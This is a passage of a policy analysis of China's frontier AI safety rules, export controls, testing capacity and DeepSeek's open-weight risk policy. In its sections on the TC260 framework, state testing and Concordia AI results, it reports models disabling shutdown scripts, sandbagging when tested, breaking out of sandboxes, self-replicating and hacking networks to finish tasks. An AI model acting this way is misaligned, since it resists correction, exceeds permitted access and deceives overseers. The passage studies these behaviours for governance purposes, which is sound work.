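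- **Not covered:** technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and foreign customers' use of a model through an app, a website or a programming interface.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that some designs for advanced AI chips would also be banned.

A developer needs an export licence to install a restricted Chinese model on a foreign bank's own servers, but not to let the bank use the model over the internet, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted by Xinhua. A developer can get an automatic licence if it puts the model on its own cloud servers abroad or releases its technology as open source. The ministry says a company in either case can basically export as soon as it reports.

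Registration has placed very little burden on the champions so far, though that will change if officials start refusing licences. The form mainly covers who is exporting what to whom, for what use and at what price. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. As *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out, people abroad were already using DeepSeek, so the registration gave the state more information without giving foreign users much that was new.

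The companies helped shape the proposal. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said officials had fully heard the main companies' suggestions beforehand. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the text reflected many of the companies' concerns, and that officials had kept adjusting the technical limits to keep up with the industry. Yuyuan Tantian was trying to calm investors, so it had reason to choose a favorable anecdote, but the ministry describes the process similarly.

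The result is also milder than the limits on foreign access to China's best models that officials discussed with companies earlier in 2026, because it doesn't restrict online access. The companies may have talked officials out of those limits, or officials may have decided on their own that they didn't want to lose foreign customers.

### Keeping people at home

Staff can take technology abroad in their heads, which no export licence covers, but the evidence for travel limits is thin. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek employees surrendered their passports, but these reports don't establish a general rule for AI staff. A company might also hold passports on its own initiative, to protect trade secrets or please officials. Without a known order or agency behind the practice, we can infer little from it about what the state is willing to impose.

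### What the cases share

In each of the three main cases, Beijing could name a threat that involved foreigners. Nvidia's chips might contain hidden access or leave China dependent on Washington, Meta might acquire Chinese technology, and a foreign group might get hold of an AI that writes malware.

Each case also depended on an act that officials could see. An order for thousands of chips leaves invoices, a sale changes the owner, and a licence to a foreign customer needs a contract. One agency could then intervene without waiting for the others. This was clearest in the Manus case, where the commerce ministry began the inquiry but the NDRC ended it. Responsibility for chips was more mixed, since the CAC reportedly told companies to stop buying them and MIIT is now asking about resuming purchases.

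Other Chinese companies often gained. Huawei and Cambricon got customers, and Tencent and its partners got Manus back. The export controls fit this pattern less well. They may keep Chinese technology away from foreign rivals, but DeepSeek gains nothing from the paperwork the controls require.

Suppose a rule required developers to test, before using a new model internally, whether it would copy itself to other servers or resist being shut down. Such a rule would have few of the same features.

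| Feature | In the three cases | Duty to test for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Clear threat | Foreign access, dependence or leakage | Partly: officials name the risk, but China has had no known disaster of this kind |
| Visible act | A purchase, a sale or a transfer | No: a skipped test leaves no trace outside the company |
| One agency able to act | Yes, though others took part | Not yet |
| Gain for domestic suppliers | Chipmakers and investors, but not clearly under the export controls | Hardly any, except for testing firms |

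The first row is changing. The ministry's spokesperson said the export controls were partly meant to keep AI under human control and prevent its misuse. AsiaOne reports that in September Beijing and Washington set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. If the leadership came to treat loss of control as a national security threat as serious as losing technology to Meta, it could assign the job to one agency and pay for the testers, so the other rows would matter less.

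The export proposal also includes a way to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, which a safety rule would need. According to Yuyuan Tantian, its numerical markers include training that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than two trillion parameters, and abilities among the top ten in the world. Reaching 10²⁶ calculations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. Officials could copy these markers into a safety rule, though they would have to decide who ranks the models' abilities.

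But a model that escaped its developer's control in Hangzhou would have broken no export rule.

The three cases show that Beijing can stop a purchase, undo a sale or hold up a transfer abroad, and that it is willing to do so for goals it ranks very high. Even then, companies got refunds and automatic licences, and may soon get an exception. The cases don't show how high Beijing ranks the risk of losing control of AI, because none of the orders required a company to give up anything mainly to reduce that risk.

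### Prohibition and supervision

Even a government that was very worried about loss of control might find it easier to ban a sale than to supervise a laboratory. To ban Meta's purchase of Manus, the NDRC needed to know only that the purchase had happened. It announced the ban in one sentence, and anyone could later check whether the company had changed hands.

A testing duty would require continuous work. If ten developers each released four important models a year and each test took six weeks, a regulator that did the testing itself would have 240 weeks of work a year, enough to need at least five teams working year-round. The teams would have to judge results that are rarely a plain yes or no, and a model might behave well only because it had detected the test. Officials would also need to explain to a developer why its model had failed. These demands would make the duty resemble the long,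 evidence-heavy merger review that the NDRC avoided in the Manus case.

Yuyuan Tantian is more optimistic. It argues that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but checking its safety doesn't require retraining it, so research institutes and governments that could never build such a model can still test it. It is right that testing takes less computing power. But testing also requires skilled people, who are scarce, and outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access.

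Beijing already runs continuous technical supervision where it cares enough, as with the CAC's filing system, so difficulty is only a partial excuse for not doing the same for AI safety. The filing system works partly because the agency had years of experience in censorship. A reviewer can recognise a banned answer about separatism in seconds, but nobody has comparable practice in recognising a model that is about to evade its operators. Building that skill would take several years even if the leaders ordered it now.

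Supervision also gives companies more chances to bargain. The Manus order left Meta little choice but to comply or defy it. A developer facing a test can argue about the method, the pass mark and the date, and ask for more time because an American rival is about to release something better. ByteDance and Alibaba may soon win an exception even from a simple instruction not to buy a chip. They release a new model every few months, so they could ask for exceptions from testing several times a year.

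## Which frontier safety duties exist, and which of them bind?

No binding rule in China requires a developer to find out whether its best model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or whether people could reliably shut it down. Officials have written a great deal about these dangers since 2024, but almost none of it carries a penalty. Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts the country's AI policies into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The table sorts the official measures that touch on severe risks in the same way.

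| Measure | Who must do what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures and generative AI filing (2023) | Providers of public services test for 31 risks, mostly about content, and act against illegal use | CAC | No filing number, a warning or suspension; fines only under other laws |
| AI ethics review measures (April 2026) | Universities, institutes and companies review AI projects before they go ahead | Their own committee or an outside centre, plus experts for some projects | Light penalties at most, unless a statute applies |
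| Supreme People's Court opinion (September 2026) | Developers and providers take proper care | Judges, if someone sues | Compensation, if the company was at fault |
| Emergency response guidelines (September 2025) | Providers prepare for incidents, grade them and report the serious ones | Mostly the company itself | Nothing under the guidelines |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Developers, operators and users follow safety guidance | Nobody in particular | Nothing |
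| MIIT safety benchmark (begun July 2026) | Nothing yet | An MIIT research centre | Nothing |
| Agent safety report (2026) | Nothing; it proposes eight standards | Nobody | Nothing |
| CAC warnings (September 2026) | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Life-cycle safety standards (announced November 2026) | Not yet written | Not yet known | Not yet known |

### Ethics review

The ethics review measures come closest to a binding duty on frontier developers because they apply before a project goes ahead, while the filing system applies only at public launch. Universities, research institutes and companies must have committees that review their AI projects. Certain high-risk projects need a further expert review, as aisafetychina explains. A diligent committee could delay a training run, which the CAC's filing officers have no procedure for doing.

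The measures might achieve little. A committee at DeepSeek or Alibaba would be judging its own employer's most valuable project, and aisafetychina describes no duty to test a model for dangerous abilities. The measures' effect depends largely on supporting standards that two research institutes, CAICT and CESI, plan to write on risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. CAICT is also considering opening its own review centre, so it could end up applying standards it helped to write. Because the measures are only a departmental rule, they can impose only light penalties on their own.

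### The framework from 2024 to 2026

The fullest official account of severe AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance.

The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a declaration and the second, released in September 2025, an instruction manual. The first version already covered frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted at the time. Its examples included people using AI to gain knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons and, in the extreme case, an AI becoming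 self-aware and escaping human control, but its countermeasures were general.

Version 2.0 was much more specific about weapons. TC260 warned that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. It told developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of their training sets. Sheehan and Singer say the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models inevitably absorb such knowledge. But filtering training data doesn't address retrieval, because a developer can filter perfectly and still sell a chatbot that finds the same documents online.

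The 2025 text added practical measures against loss of control, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages and systems should have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so they could finish a task, and of models that detected they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Other models broke out of their isolated environment and into real systems while trying to raise their test scores. TC260 lists this behaviour among the inherent defects of models, alongside made-up answers, so it now treats part of the problem as an engineering fault that a developer should fix. The preface also says that AI's recursive self-improvement calls for vigilance, because the technology might develop faster than people can foresee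 or control.

Agents take up far more of version 3.0. They have their own risk category, which covers stolen identities, excessive permissions, faulty planning, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. TC260 also describes an agent that starts a cyberattack to achieve a legitimate goal. The appendix on managing agents fills nine pages of the Chinese text, while the other two appendices together fill five.

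Open-weight models entered the framework in 2025, when TC260 warned that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to assessing the spread of flaws more carefully. The main difficulty, as Version 3.0 states, is that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and the developer can't repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models for safety rules that outsiders can't inspect and users can't adjust. This criticism is fair, and it also suits Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights.

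Companies help write these documents. Version 2.0 lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that industry took part in the third version alongside research institutes and a CAC technical centre. The result still describes deceptive models more frankly than any binding Chinese rule, which suggests that companies haven't emptied it of content. But it calls AI innovation and development the first priority, and its list of safety risks includes other countries' export controls, which are a problem for China's chip supply rather than a danger from AI.

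### How a voluntary framework can start to bind

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview reported in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. His interviewer had pointed out that version 3.0 prohibits certain uses of downloaded open models. Because the framework is voluntary, a user who ignores that prohibition breaks no law unless another law covers the same conduct.

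TC260 can also turn parts of the framework into standards, and has done so quickly before. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024, a draft plan for the standards to implement it followed in January 2025, and the labelling rules were in force by September 2025. If the agent appendix moved at the same speed, developers would face a standard by autumn 2027. But the labelling rules are a poor guide to the timing, because engineers already knew how to label images, while nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an agent would resist being shut down.

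The standard on grading risk is the one to watch. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. A regulator could attach heavier duties to the upper levels. But two of the three criteria concern how people use the system, so a very capable model that only its developer's engineers can use might get a low grade when loss of control matters most.

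### Incidents and agents

Under TC260's emergency response guidelines of 22 September 2025, a provider should prepare a response team and run drills. When an incident happens, the provider should assign it one of four severity levels, contain the damage by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if the incident is significant. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security belongs in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data belongs in the level below.

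The guidelines cover three kinds of incident: harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. A chatbot that gave out hacking techniques would come under harmful content. A model that copied itself to an outside server would be harder to classify, because the guidelines' examples of cyberattacks are attacks on the AI system, such as tampering with a model. AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control, or to dangerous misuse beyond cyberattacks. It still suggests that the reporting channels could later be used for more serious incidents. This is plausible, because an engineer who discovers that a model has escaped its test environment is better off if she already has a number to call and has practised the response.

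The committee's 90-page report on agents, published in spring 2026, goes into more technical detail. It maps 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action. Most are everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Six of the eight standards it proposes, including one on security testing, are priorities for the next year or two. aisafetychina reads the report as a move from one-off warnings, such as those about the agent OpenClaw earlier that year, to more systematic rules. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) also reports that the government is working on concrete rules for agents, intended to leave decisions with the user.

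### MIIT's benchmark and the warnings of September 2026

MIIT's safety benchmark is probably less relevant to frontier risks than it sounds. The ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre announced it on 13 July 2026 and asked companies and experts to help build it, apparently with applications due the next day. According to Chen, it will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories.

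Those are the same numbers as in the standard behind the generative AI filing, and that standard has no category for severe risks. If the lists match, as seems likely, MIIT is building a better way to run the content tests that companies already face, with automated stress tests and attempts to get past a model's refusals. But a model that refuses more reliably can still have dangerous abilities.

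Two months later Beijing's language became much more alarmed. Concordia AI reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Within days Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for China to swiftly create a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Hacking seems to have changed minds in Beijing. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* describes a small team in California that said it had used AI to build a worm able to compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, Tencent's app.

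In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals threatened human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. None of these statements requires DeepSeek to do anything, but they make it harder for officials to argue that severe risks are a foreign concern and for companies to argue that they didn't know about them.

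### What Beijing announced in November 2026

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the innovation and high technology department at the NDRC, China's planning commission, told a press conference that the government would speed up "fundamental and comprehensive" AI legislation, Caixin reported. He also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethics norms covering AI's whole life cycle.

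The foreign press presented this as a plan for safety rules covering AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of that coverage, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies the rules would probably affect. It found no timetable or text for the rules.

The rules' legal form matters more than their breadth. Wang promised legislation for AI in general, but in Caixin's account, the phrase about the whole life cycle refers to standards and ethics norms. He didn't say whether the standards would be mandatory or recommended. Companies could legally ignore recommended standards, even if those standards covered development, which the Interim Measures exempt.

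The comprehensive law has been on and off official plans since 2023, and officials have promised at least three times in 2026 to speed it up. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up *research* on AI legislation. By 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, was promising to speed up the legislative process for an AI Law, according to IT之家. The wording has grown firmer each time, which is mildly encouraging, but no official has given a date for the law.

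Another reason for caution is that Wang works for the NDRC, whose main job is to promote industry. The NDRC may therefore want an AI law mainly to give investors predictable rules. Such a law could still include a safety duty with a proper fine, though there is no clause to assess yet. Because it promotes industry, the NDRC might be better placed than the CAC to get such a duty accepted.

### The Supreme Court's opinion

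Courts offer a route to binding duties that needs no new law. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for harms such as deepfakes, voice cloning and false AI answers. The articles rest on existing statutes, including the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, according to *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026).

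For AI that exists only as software, the court chose fault-based liability, so a victim must show that the provider did something wrong, not just that the AI caused harm. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports two features that could matter for frontier developers. The official commentary says that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with the user. The standard is also harsher for AI with a physical body, such as a robot.

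A voluntary framework could help define the care that the law requires, although no reported case has gone that far. Suppose a logistics company uses an AI agent to manage deliveries, the agent breaks into a supplier's network to get a schedule it needs, and the supplier sues the developer. Two years ago the developer could have argued that nobody expected an agent to do this. TC260 has now described almost exactly this behaviour in an official document, so a judge could reasonably ask what the developer did about it.

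The supplier would still have a hard time. The developer holds most of the evidence, and the developer, the logistics company and the maker of the agent's tools would blame one another. Judges also know that Beijing favours the industry. In the worst cases, no company could pay for the damage.

### Could the filing system become a gate for dangerous models?

The quickest route to binding frontier safety rules might be to use the existing filing process. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this claim in its headline, and the claim has considerable merit. The CAC already gets access to a model before launch, with the filters off, and can withhold a filing number indefinitely. A country starting from nothing would need years to build such a process.

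The CAC's review process screens chatbots for unacceptable content. At least five parts of it would have to change before it could stop a model with dangerous capabilities.

| | Filing now | What a frontier gate would need | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Launch of a public service | A set amount of training or ability, before first use | CAC for public services; a new rule for the rest |
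| Tests | 31 risks, with 90% of answers clean | Serious attempts to make the model hack, assist with pathogens or evade shutdown | TC260, or the CAC informally |
| Evaluators | Content reviewers and contractors | Specialists with deep access to the model | Leaders who assign people and money |
| Internal use | Exempt | Covered, with access to logs | The agencies behind the Interim Measures, or legislators |
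| Penalties | No number, warning or suspension | Large fines, above all for hiding results | Legislators or the State Council |

In principle, the tests are the easiest part to change. Officials already use their own questions, so they could quickly add a hacking exercise without telling anyone, but the scoring would need more thought. A pass mark of 90% makes sense for offensive answers, where one more or less changes little, but not for a dangerous ability. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts to break into a network would pass with a score of 98%. Yet an attacker who lets it try 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The model may also hide what it can do, as TC260 now acknowledges, so a good result would be less reliable than in a test of political answers.

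Choosing what should trigger an assessment is harder. The CAC has shown that it can write triggers other than a launch. According to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation, providers of what appear to be AI companion services must also do a security assessment after a major technical change, or once they pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. User counts are a sensible measure of how many people a manipulative companion could hurt, but they don't measure the risk from a model that only a few engineers are running. A trigger based on dangerous abilities is circular, because nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has tested it. The export proposal of October 2026 partly avoids this by using the amount of training as one marker, which a developer knows before training starts.

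Covering internal use would require changing the law itself, and influential people regard the present exemption as a strength. The lead drafters of two AI laws proposed by scholars wrote an article in *Science* with colleagues who included employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The article argues that Chinese rules help innovation by concentrating on services and exempting research and open-source releases, according to AI Safety in China. It also recommends more caution about frontier models and better evidence of safety from developers. Treating the strongest models differently therefore has some support, even among people inside the companies.

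Without a proper penalty, the filing requirement would constrain only companies that want to launch something. Withholding a filing number hurts a developer with a finished chatbot, but not one that keeps a dangerous model for its own engineers or conceals a bad test result. Even the highest fine in the revised Cybersecurity Law would hardly affect a company as rich as DeepSeek.

The claim that China already has a system for screening out dangerous models is therefore about half right. If Beijing came to fear a particular model, the CAC could immediately keep it off the Chinese consumer market. But under the current rules, the CAC couldn't use the filing system to identify which models are dangerous.

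### Does the state have people who can test frontier models?

China has many researchers who can test AI for dangerous behaviour. A team at Shanghai AI Lab tested whether agents would copy themselves without permission when their servers were overloaded or their resources were cut. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency to do so. Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere used 429 known toxins and viral proteins to test AI models that design proteins, and got past the safeguards up to 70% of the time. A group centred on Fudan University automated the building of test environments for agents and found that weaker agents cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguise the harm they cause.

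Institutions close to the government do this work too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. That ranking came before the warnings of September 2026, but it suggests that a state testing team would have put other risks first.

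An official test would be harder to run than an academic study. The academics could mostly choose models that were already available and publish an average. A regulator would have to get access to an unreleased model, reach a verdict in a few weeks and defend it to Alibaba's engineers, who know the model far better. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. They also said methods for measuring AI risks were immature everywhere, so more staff alone wouldn't produce a reliable test for loss of control.

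It is also unclear who would be in charge. In early 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at a summit in France, presenting it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). By that September, Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation that China was setting up to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That may suit diplomats, but it doesn't provide a laboratory with permanent staff and the right to enter DeepSeek's offices.

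The state could probably staff a narrow mandatory test of models' hacking skills within a year or so, with people borrowed from universities and its cybersecurity agencies. The number of models would be manageable, perhaps 40 a year compared with the 800 or so filings that the CAC now accepts. Testing for biological risks would take longer to set up, because testers need laboratory knowledge and clearance to handle dangerous information. Assessing the risk of loss of control would remain partly a matter of judgement for some time.

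Borrowed testers would bring their own ties to the industry. One of the more worrying Chinese studies of agents was by researchers from a Beijing university and China Mobile, which later invested in DeepSeek. The study found misbehaviour rates above 65% in eight of ten leading models when only a malicious act would complete the task.

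## Would Beijing stop a champion from releasing a dangerous open-weight model?

If a state testing team found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model, the response would depend heavily on whether the weights were already public. Before release, the developer can fix the model, limit who uses it or switch it off, but afterwards anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it. The start-up Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and put the full weights online on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Officials would have had to find any problem before then to stop copies from spreading.

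Downloaders can also remove a model's safeguards, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should publish weights only with credible evidence that they can reduce the risks. Some Chinese specialists share the worry. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that at a roundtable China's Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University warned about losing track of published weights.

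### Why Beijing wants open weights

Open weights help Chinese developers get around their shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Scientific American reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of K3's launch because it couldn't serve them all. Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could run K3 on their own machines.

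Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can tune their hardware to a model once they have its weights. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so they need the help. Washington has no good way to respond. Its only rule on exporting model weights, issued in January 2025, exempted published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect.

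Releasing open models can also increase China's influence abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, with AI companies giving the weights away, selling the products around them and profiting from the dependency.

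Cheung and Wang add a security argument. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut it off. That is true, but the weights don't have to be public. Beijing could order a champion to give the army a private copy and withhold the weights from everyone else.

The companies have their own reasons to publish. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said his company changed its mind about keeping its best model closed because of DeepSeek's success with R1. He also said Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning access to a model on a Chinese company's servers. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API before publishing its top weights again with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Alibaba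 closed the model for business reasons, because it wants customers to use its large cloud business.

A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced weights changes little, because hardly anyone has the hardware to use such a model at a scale that would threaten China. This was a decent argument about K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It was weaker a month later, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. That model has about 750 billion parameters and beat K3 on many benchmarks, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. The argument won't hold for long if capable models keep getting smaller.

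### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. The company describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). It covers four areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, including a model that copies or improves itself

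DeepSeek will approve its hosted services and its weights separately, so a model approved for its website won't automatically be approved for download. This is sensible because people who download the weights don't get the filters that run on the company's servers. DeepSeek will therefore remove those filters when it tests any model it plans to publish, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

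DeepSeek's conditions for publishing a model's weights depend on how the model compares with other developers' models in each risk area, rather than in overall ability, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the normal safety assessment |
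| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Compare the risk with its red lines, reduce the risk, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, record the evidence and get the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. The company draws on the red lines in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities (凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026)).

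The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate models independent from those that release them. But the committee members work for DeepSeek, and Liang controls nearly all of the company's votes. If he badly wanted to publish a model, they would find it hard to refuse.

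Outsiders will see only part of the process. Each model's documentation will state the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing, but the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. It also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so honest experts could disagree about how much margin is enough without outsiders knowing.

### One model through the tiers

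Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and its testers score each dangerous ability out of 100. The scores are invented, and the real policy has no such scale.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
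| Loss of control | 55 | 60 | 80 | L1 |

DeepSeek could first approve the model for its website, with filters in place. Before it published the weights, the cyber score would trigger the L2 conditions. The testers would remove the filters, measure how much the model could help an attacker and compare the result with the red line. They might retrain the model to refuse more requests, or suggest giving it to security companies a few weeks before everyone else. The committee would then decide on the release.

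Now suppose that a rival publishes an open-weight model with a cyber score of 78 a week before the committee meets. DeepSeek's model then scores below the strongest open-weight model, so it falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though its hacking ability hasn't changed.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since a weaker model gives criminals little if they can already download a better one. But a second model can still add to the danger if it is cheaper to run or easier to strip of its safeguards. The policy also lets the least careful developer set the standard for DeepSeek. If every Chinese company adopted the same tiers, one reckless release would loosen the standard for all of them, and the next could loosen it slightly more.

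The tiers also work badly when open models catch up with closed ones. Zhipu said GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). If an open model scored 90 and the best closed one 85, a DeepSeek model that scored 87 would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3. A cautious company would treat it as L3. DeepSeek could avoid the problem by adding a fixed level of danger above which a model always needs the committee's approval.

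### What the other developers have done

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners would test it first, then customers would get API access, and finally Zhipu would publish the weights.

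Interconnects guesses that Zhipu usually releases a model within days of finishing it, so two weeks was a real delay. The delay gives defenders a chance to find some flaws before attackers can use the model. But many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a fix, even after they learn they need one. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their best hacking models and can keep that requirement for as long as they like (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), but Zhipu can't restrict who uses a model after publishing it.

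Moonshot seems to have strengthened its safeguards later. An American and British government analysis, which Webster quotes, found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". In late October, Concordia AI reported that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber use. Those curbs could make Moonshot's own service safer, but they won't change the copies of K3 that people downloaded in July.

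Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. Because ByteDance keeps its main models closed, the department could still restrict a model months after launch. An equally good department at DeepSeek or Moonshot, which publish their models' weights, would have to get everything right before release.

These steps go further than the industry's first joint promise, the AI Safety Commitments of 24 December 2024. The 17 Chinese companies that signed, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, allow outside oversight and study the risks of AI agents. The industry body behind the commitments works closely with CAICT, a think tank under MIIT. CAICT asked the signatories to report their progress by 15 March 2025.

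The pledge said less about when a model becomes too dangerous than the commitments that companies from several countries, including three from China, had made in Seoul seven months earlier. DeepSeek's policy starts to fill that gap, but it took almost two years to appear, and DeepSeek still decides whether it has kept its own promise.

### What Concordia AI's tests found

Concordia AI also tests models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which combines standard benchmarks with attempts to break a model's safeguards. An earlier edition, described in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracked 15 developers worldwide and gave their models risk scores for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

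The 2026 results are worrying. In May the platform's tests showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the platform reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform weeks earlier, so part of the jump may reflect harder or different tests.

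Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives more precise numbers for DeepSeek. DeepSeek commissioned the study, which came out a week before the risk policy. The testers used the model through an API, with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Below the best open and closed models in all five areas tested |
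| Rewriting a script that would shut it down | 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, 12% with them |
| Safety score when attackers adapt their tricks | Falls by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 |
| Effect of guardrails on resistance to attack | Improves by 18.2 to 47.3 points |

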